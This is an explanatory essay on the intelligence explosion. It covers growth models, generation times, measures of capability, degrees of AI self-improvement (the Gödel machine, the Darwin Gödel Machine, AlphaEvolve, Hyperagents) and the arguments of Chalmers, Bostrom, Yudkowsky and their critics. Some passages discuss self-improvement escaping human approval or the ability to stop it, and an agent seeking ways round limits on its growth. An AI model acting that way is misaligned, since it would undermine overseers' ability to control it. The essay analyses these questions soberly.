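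Moravec thought his assumption was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He weakened the assumption and was surprised that the singularity remained when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, though it disappeared when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity. If A and k both start at 1, growth reaches infinity after 10 units of time when p is 1.1 and after 100 when p is 1.01. Whether growth ever reaches infinity can therefore depend on a difference in p too small for anyone to measure in AI progress.

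Several researchers found that the human population fitted such a curve well until about 1970, when it fell below the curve. The economist Michael Kremer explained the earlier pattern by supposing that more people produce more inventions, which support more people. Sandberg argues that we should judge a model by how well it fits the ordinary part of the curve, and treat an infinity as a sign that something outside the model will take over before then. On this view, the date of the infinity isn't a forecast, though the model could still be right about very fast growth in the years before it.

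### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with A^p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. More generally, A could rise at a speed f(A) that depends in any way on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the total is infinite, there is no singularity.

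One rule that gives an infinite total is f(A) = A log(A), under which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 10, A will be 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date.

Such a rule could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they built a little on one another's work. Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a power above 1, since he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In his own model, computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg finds this assumption hard to justify, and points out that if knowledge had any positive effect on those resources, the equations would again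 reach infinity.

If improvement were continuous, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity would be rare, because only a narrow range of rules like A log(A) produces it. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm was enough to produce a singularity again.

### Generation time

Improvement happens in rounds rather than continuously, because developers have to train and test an AI system before it can help them build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A round doesn't have to produce a separate model, since an agent might also improve the program that runs it.

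The last column of the table uses a fixed generation time of half a year. After four years, when the continuous curve reaches infinity, A is only about 17.8. It then rises to about 92 in year five, 1,700 in year six and 400 billion in year eight. Growth is still explosive, but A can't become infinite, because there are only sixteen rounds in eight years and each adds a finite amount. The same is true of any fixed generation time, however large the gains.

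For a finite-time singularity in a process made of separate rounds, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- The Zeno condition requires the generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. In symbols, the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, where Tₙ is the length of round n.
- The boundlessness condition requires the gains to add up without limit, so that A eventually passes every level.

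The name Zeno comes from the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, which uses the same series as Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, meets both conditions. Each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take 2, 1, ½, … years. These times add up to four years, and speed grows without limit as the doublings continue. But the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, and no one could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes.

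How fast the generation times shrink matters far more than how large the gains are. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no singularity occurs even if each round multiplies A by an astronomical number. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01, the total is about 100 times the length of the first round. A then reaches infinity within that time even if the rounds add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, gains so small that a billion rounds would raise A by only about 21. Both cases are wildly unrealistic, but they show why large gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

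How far the generation time could fall depends on which part of AI development the AI systems are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that software has the shortest delays because improving it mainly requires training new models, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. Ord estimates that a round of improvement could take decades for a new chip-making technology, months for better training methods and seconds for changes to the program that runs an agent. He expects the gains from the fastest rounds to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because those rounds change only a small part of the system.

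This is a good reason to doubt that AI capability will approach infinity on any date, but it isn't much reassurance about safety. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks that would be enough to create many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

### The phases of an explosion

Suppose that in the series 2, 1, ½, … years, no round can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years and make A 32 times as large. After that, the doubling time stays at one month, so A grows about 4,000-fold each year. Growth is faster than exponential while the rounds are getting shorter, and becomes exponential, at a much higher rate than at the start, once their length stops changing.

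Ord considers a pattern like this plausible and divides it into four phases. In phase 0, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. In phase 1, AI does more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs. In phase 2, research is fully automated but the generation time can't fall much further, so growth continues at a high exponential rate. In phase 3, progress slows as it approaches a ceiling, making the whole curve S-shaped. This assumes that each round increases A by the same percentage. If each round added the same amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

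The ceiling could be well below the physical limits on intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their own limits first, or there might be too little training data for some skills. An explosion could also stall early because of weaknesses in the AI system that started it, so explosions that start from different systems might end at different levels.

Someone in the middle of such a process would find it hard to predict how it would continue. If capability grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, someone using the equation with A^p might conclude that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. The reverse mistake is also possible, because slow growth over one period doesn't rule out much faster growth later. Ord suggests that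 governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

All of these curves depend on assigning a number to capability. When Yudkowsky argued that computing power would go to infinity, Hanson's first objection was that computing power isn't the same as smartness.

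Even for a single skill, the shape of the progress curve depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. If we measure those odds instead, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord sees no agreed reason to say that either measure gives the true rate of progress.

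The exponent p also changes with the scale. In the worked case with p = 1.5, the square root of A follows the same kind of equation with p = 2, and the square of A follows it with p = 1.25. All three reach infinity at four years, because when a number grows without limit, so do its square root and its square. Its logarithm also grows without limit, but much more slowly. In Moravec's first model, knowledge is the logarithm of computer speed, so it is only about 7 when speed is 1,000, but both become infinite at the same time. The choice of scale therefore heavily affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but usually not whether there is a singularity.

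Whether progress reaches infinity can depend on how it is measured, because one measure may have a maximum when another doesn't. Suppose an AI system fails 4% of its tasks one year, then 3%, 2%, 1% and finally none. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Nothing extraordinary happens in the last year; the system just stops failing at that set of tasks. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

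A widely used measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, has the same property. It is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Ord also doubts that a rise in such a measure would shorten the generation time much.

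Many models of an intelligence explosion use computational efficiency as A, partly because it is easier to define than intelligence. With unlimited efficiency, developers could train an AI system as much as they liked on any task that a program can grade, such as proving a theorem or writing code that works. The system might still do no better than a person on tasks that no program can grade reliably.

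## What it means for an AI system to improve itself

The growth equations describe AI that improves AI, but they don't specify how much of the work the AI does. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from research in which people still do almost everything to research in which AI does it all. The term then covers an AI system that edits its own files as well as one that builds an entirely new system, even if the gains soon fizzle out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term only to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

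At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026) recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon had to ask what they meant by the term. They weren't sure whether it still applied if people did some of the steps, supplied the hardware or approved each change.

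### Three degrees

AI can take part in building AI to different degrees:

- **AI assists human researchers.** A chatbot might write a short piece of code, which a researcher checks and pastes into a larger program.
- **AI does most of the work under human direction.** People choose the problem and decide what counts as success, while agents write the code and run the experiments.
- **AI designs and trains its successor alone.** This includes deciding what is worth trying.

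Evidence that an AI system has reached one degree of self-improvement doesn't establish that it can reach the next, because the work that people still do may be the hardest to automate. Anthropic reports that its models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remain far behind them at choosing goals. An AI system could write all of a company's code and still depend on people to choose the goals.

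A small test by Conitzer shows another gap, between training a new model and training one as capable as its builder. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tested various changes with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the one that built it. Conitzer attributes this largely to the small amount of compute available to an ordinary user, and a company could supply much more. Still, the process can continue only if the successor is at least as good at AI research as its builder, and this model fell far short of that.

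### Three senses of "without human control"

People who say that AI could improve itself without human control may mean that the process needs no human labour, that no person approves the changes, or that nobody could stop it. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

| Example | Do people do the research? | Do people approve each change? | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
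| An AI system does all the research on a company's computers, but a manager must accept each change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programmers write the code and tests for a self-improving agent, and software keeps any change that passes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Volunteers around the world improve a published model by hand, each approving their own changes | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

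The manager's approval might not mean much. Conitzer compares the manager to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people may find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI system that argues for a change they don't understand. There is also pressure to drop the approval step. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its models were producing much more code.

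Most published research resembles the middle row, with some human checking afterwards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that in nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the improvements while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Few systems improve themselves with no human review, and even fewer of those also rewrite their own standard of success.

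The last column is about loss of control. A fully automated process might still be easy to stop if it runs on one company's computers and the company can cut the power. Competition can make stopping difficult even when people do much of the work. Anthropic says one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

### Three routes to better AI

The most direct way for an AI system to improve itself is to improve its code and designs, including training methods, network structures and chips. Genewein and colleagues compare this to genetic evolution, except that AI systems can alter their "genes" quickly and precisely. Automatic searches for better network structures and training settings are already a limited form of this.

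Better training data can make a system more capable without any change to its design. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one correct solution. If an automatic checker picks out the correct solutions, developers can train the next model to produce them on its first attempt. That model can then try harder problems.

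This depends on the checker. Genewein and colleagues note that models trained repeatedly on their own output, without careful selection, can stop improving or get worse. Similarly, Chen, Wang and Qu report that in research on self-correction, language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Researchers therefore began giving them external checks, such as running the code, which made the systems more reliable but less autonomous.

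A group of AI agents can also improve by dividing up the work. If specialists need less compute for the same job, the group can use the saved compute to run more agents, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also needed to grow or hunt his own food. They don't know how important specialisation will be for AI. Today's groups of agents gain mainly from working in parallel, because agents with different roles are often the same general model with different instructions.

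### The Gödel machine: proof before change

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, designed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work used mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which are statements that it takes as true. They describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings and its utility function, a formula that scores how well things go.
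2. While the problem-solver works, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove a theorem about each one. The theorem states that u(switch now) > u(keep the current program), where u is the expected utility.
3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace the problem-solver, the proof searcher or both.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes everything the current program might do later, such as finding an even better rewrite. The machine therefore switches only if switching now is better than waiting, so it doesn't take the first small gain at the expense of a larger one. It doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one part of its proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

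No part of the software is permanently protected from change. The machine can change its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber also allows the machine to build itself faster hardware if it can prove that this would be worthwhile.

The requirement for proof is also the design's main weakness. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot make some changes that would help. A more practical problem is that few useful changes to a modern AI system can be proved to help. A new testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms, so a machine whose axioms describe the world wrongly could prove that a harmful change was an improvement.

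### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system began with one simple coding agent, built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
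2. The parent examined records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.
3. The system tested the resulting agent on programming tasks. It began with ten tasks and gave more to agents that did well.
4. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

The last rule let the system recover from setbacks. Two of the changes that led to the best agent initially lowered the score, but later versions scored higher than all their predecessors.

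After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and edit small parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

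They also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that it helped to let the agent making the changes change too.

The program around the language model improved, while the model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they left this for later because training is expensive. The result shows that an agent can make better use of a fixed model, which is a much smaller achievement than building a better model.

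### AlphaEvolve: savings in real AI training

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to search for better algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and evaluator code. The language models propose changes to the program, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best correct versions go into a database that the system draws on in the next round.

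According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of these programs schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made a matrix multiplication step in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving was small because, as these figures imply, that step took only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a way to simplify a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

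Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve helped train the main component of its own successor. This loop is real but weak. If each round only cut training time by 1%, halving it would take about 69 rounds. Faster training also doesn't automatically make the next AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements.

During an AlphaEvolve run, the user's program improves while the goal, the evaluator and the language models stay fixed. Setting these up can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to score the results. AlphaEvolve saved labour on the search itself, where Google reports that days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert effort. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update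 to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Hyperagents: changing how the changes are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the fact that modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at improving its own code. This doesn't hold for most other skills, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing software. People wrote the step that determined what each agent should improve, and the agents couldn't change it.

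*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed that restriction by combining the part of the agent that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, and letting the agent edit all of it. Starting from simple code, the agents added a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked. They improved at programming about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing reward signals for robots.

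In the most interesting experiment, agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics went on to produce better agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that makes the changes, which is good evidence that the agents had learned something general about how to improve an agent.

Even so, the language models, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

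### How to tell whether the improver got better

A fixed procedure can produce a long series of gains simply by trying many changes and keeping the good ones, so a better final system doesn't prove that the process of improvement got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a "swap test", in which researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems the two versions produce. If the late version produces better ones, it is a better improver. To show that such gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

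Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 evaluated at least two reruns of the whole process, so many of the others could have reported one lucky run.

### Three borderline cases

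A compiler is a program that turns code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Many compilers can compile themselves. Suppose a programmer adds a method for producing faster code to one of these. The old compiler builds the new one, which then recompiles its own source code so that it runs faster too. A third round would normally produce the same program, because the compiler can't invent another method. The compiler applies improvements to itself, but a person has to come up with each one, so this isn't recursive self-improvement even if we count the compiler as AI.

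AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a closer case. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusts the network to choose the moves the search found, and the improved network guides a stronger search in the next games. A late version would almost certainly pass a swap test against an early one, because its games would provide better training for a new network. AlphaZero therefore improves itself recursively through data. But people designed its learning method, which never changes, and becoming superhuman at chess doesn't help it design a better AlphaZero.

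*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that rewrites mainly its own tools while it works. This process is recursive by Ord's inclusive definition if the agent uses its better tools to build still better ones. If it builds a better tool for searching code but uses it only to fix a customer's software, its work improves without making it any better at improving itself. The language model doesn't change in either case, so the gains will probably stop once the tools no longer limit the agent.

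## The argument that self-improvement would run away

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar experiments, agents rewrote their own tools, but the language model inside them stayed the same. An intelligence explosion would need a series of AI systems, each building a more capable one. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, but he didn't show that the gains would keep adding up, which Chalmers tried to do in 2010.

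### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence, which he writes as AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before long there will be human-level AI, absent defeaters.
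2. If there is human-level AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be true by definition if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater.

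Chalmers based his case for expecting human-level AI mainly on brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour. Brains seem to be physical systems that follow laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, he gave this second argument a smaller role because of a problem that Carl Shulman and Bostrom had raised. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, anyone who wonders about it will be living on one where it did. Our existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

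The step to AI+ depends on how people build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can enlarge the network, train it for longer or improve the training method, and they have done all three for years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year.

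One reason to doubt this step is that language models learn largely from human text, and people may struggle to write examples of superhuman work. Chan, Winter and colleagues observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that recent progress in maths and coding has relied instead on models learning from their own attempts, which are checked for correctness. They don't know how well this will work in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and less reliable.

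### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers uses a proof by induction to argue that AI+ would lead to superintelligence, though this could take many generations of machines. AI₁ is the first machine more intelligent than its makers, and δ (delta) is the size of its lead. AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on, with each machine more intelligent than its maker by at least δ. After enough generations, the machines exceed any chosen level of intelligence.

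The argument works only if more intelligent machines are also better designers by a large enough margin. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some agreed scale. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to get there from human level. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, even an infinite number of generations adds only about 21% in total. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so if we see one AI system build a slightly better one, we can't tell from that alone which series the gains will follow.

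Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He says that a fairly small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said that the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he was disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

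A teacher in one of his audiences had parodied Good's argument. If someone trained a "superteacher" who was better than every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form, but hardly anyone would believe the conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how much pupils can learn. AI designers may avoid the second problem because they can build larger and faster artificial brains. Whether they avoid the first depends on facts about AI research that can't be settled by the form of the argument.

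The thesis only has to hold for one type of AI system, which must keep producing proportionate gains until it reaches superintelligence. Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could use programming ability instead, if systems that were better at programming could write systems that were better still. Scientific ability would then rise too, if it was correlated with programming ability or if systems good at programming could build systems good at science. This version suits present AI systems, whose abilities are very uneven, but it adds the assumption that gains in programming would lead to gains in other abilities, which could be false.

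The argument therefore mixes claims that are true by definition with claims about the world:

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI | Empirical |
| They will build it by an extendible method, or soon find one | Empirical |
| Improving an extendible method gives a more intelligent system | True by definition |
| Better systems can design proportionately better systems | Empirical, but the answer can depend on the scale |
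| Enough proportionate gains add up to superintelligence | Mathematical, if δ is a fixed percentage |
| Systems use their abilities unless a defeater stops them | True by definition |
| No defeater will stop them | Empirical, and the conclusion leaves it open |

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide against building such systems, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its interests. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. They agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then build it first.

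### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided the question about growth into two parts:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires. If the AI system does the designing itself, optimization power might rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. The result then depends on recalcitrance:

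- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows in a straight line.
- If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed of improvement is proportional to I², which gives a finite-time singularity.

Bostrom used the last of these assumptions in his model of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

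He based the assumption on advances in software and on Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each added unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects that the number of transistors doesn't measure intelligence. The best chips came to hold about 33 million times as many transistors over fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

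The objection about effort is weaker than it looks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million, so even with eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold, which isn't far from what Bostrom assumed. The objection about intelligence is much stronger. If intelligence rises far more slowly than the number of transistors, Moore's law is poor evidence that intelligence gets easier to increase.

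### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. To show why the size of this gain matters, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

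Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, and then they shut the reactor down. They had time to do so only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken less than a second and a half. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and he points out that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium, may look for ways round whatever is slowing it down.

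He describes three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, and AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy without any one system pulling far ahead. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are so high that one system improves itself very quickly, first by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers.

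Yudkowsky defends the last possibility with evidence from human evolution. Getting from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as getting from Australopithecus to Homo erectus, so large gains in thinking ability did not need exponentially more natural selection. People then developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent of both, so he expects its growth to be much steeper.

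Yudkowsky calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is right, it shows only that natural selection didn't run into steeply diminishing returns while it was producing human brains. AI designers use different methods and start from a different point. He also lists evidence that could suggest self-improvement would fizzle out. For example, a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in its rating.

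### Chollet's objection: brains don't work alone

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he complained that people imagine a "brain in jar" that can keep getting smarter whatever its situation. He argued that intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that only a whole civilization can create superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a single person, couldn't build something greater than itself.

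Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason why it should need a lot or take decades to get it. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed everything people knew about Go after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky also thought that we can learn little about the limits of intelligence from the achievements of the cleverest people, because all human brains have almost the same design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee could not build a rocket, but people reached the Moon. Replying to a similar objection in 2012, Chalmers suggested giving the AI system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with.

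Go suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well because the whole game can be played on a computer. Many experiments on AI software can also be run entirely on a computer, but a computer can't yet reliably replace testing a new drug on patients or running a new factory. Chollet's point is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine or manufacturing than in software.

Chollet also argued that science has long been improving its own tools, yet still progresses at a roughly linear rate. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky partly agreed about recent science, but mostly blamed bureaucracy for its pace. He disagreed with Chollet's claim that our brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, progress might still be 50 times faster. The figure has no data behind it, but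 Chollet's claim is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers.

### Thorstad's objection: growth slows down

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that AI will get close to human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. Because such growth would be extraordinary, he wants extraordinary evidence for it. He also gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

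One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are soon caught. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He thinks this happens because the remaining problems are harder, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't prevent it.

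Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit self-improvement. If developers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time as much as they like, but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Finally, Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

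Chan and colleagues, who include AI pioneers and staff of leading AI companies, accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that the research workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. More efficient AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, whereas a new drug doesn't create more drug researchers. They estimate that once AI systems match human experts at a running cost similar to today's, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. The limited data they review suggest that this growth would outweigh diminishing returns. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed, and nobody yet knows which research tasks will resist automation.

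The disagreement is partly about speed. Thorstad says even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he thinks exponential growth like this is often too slow for an explosion. But twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed, so someone could reject Bostrom's 18-month model and still accept Chalmers's conclusion.

Thorstad is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom showed that rapid growth would continue. But his examples, drug discovery and farming, don't show that it would stop early, because neither produces new researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that leads to a finite-time singularity, a strong assumption. They add that nobody knows when such obstacles would start to slow AI research done by AI.

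### The objection that intelligence is social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) predicts an intelligence explosion, but not one in which a single mind improves itself to godlike intelligence. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of cooperating. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing made possible institutions that could do more than any of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they supported the whole economy.

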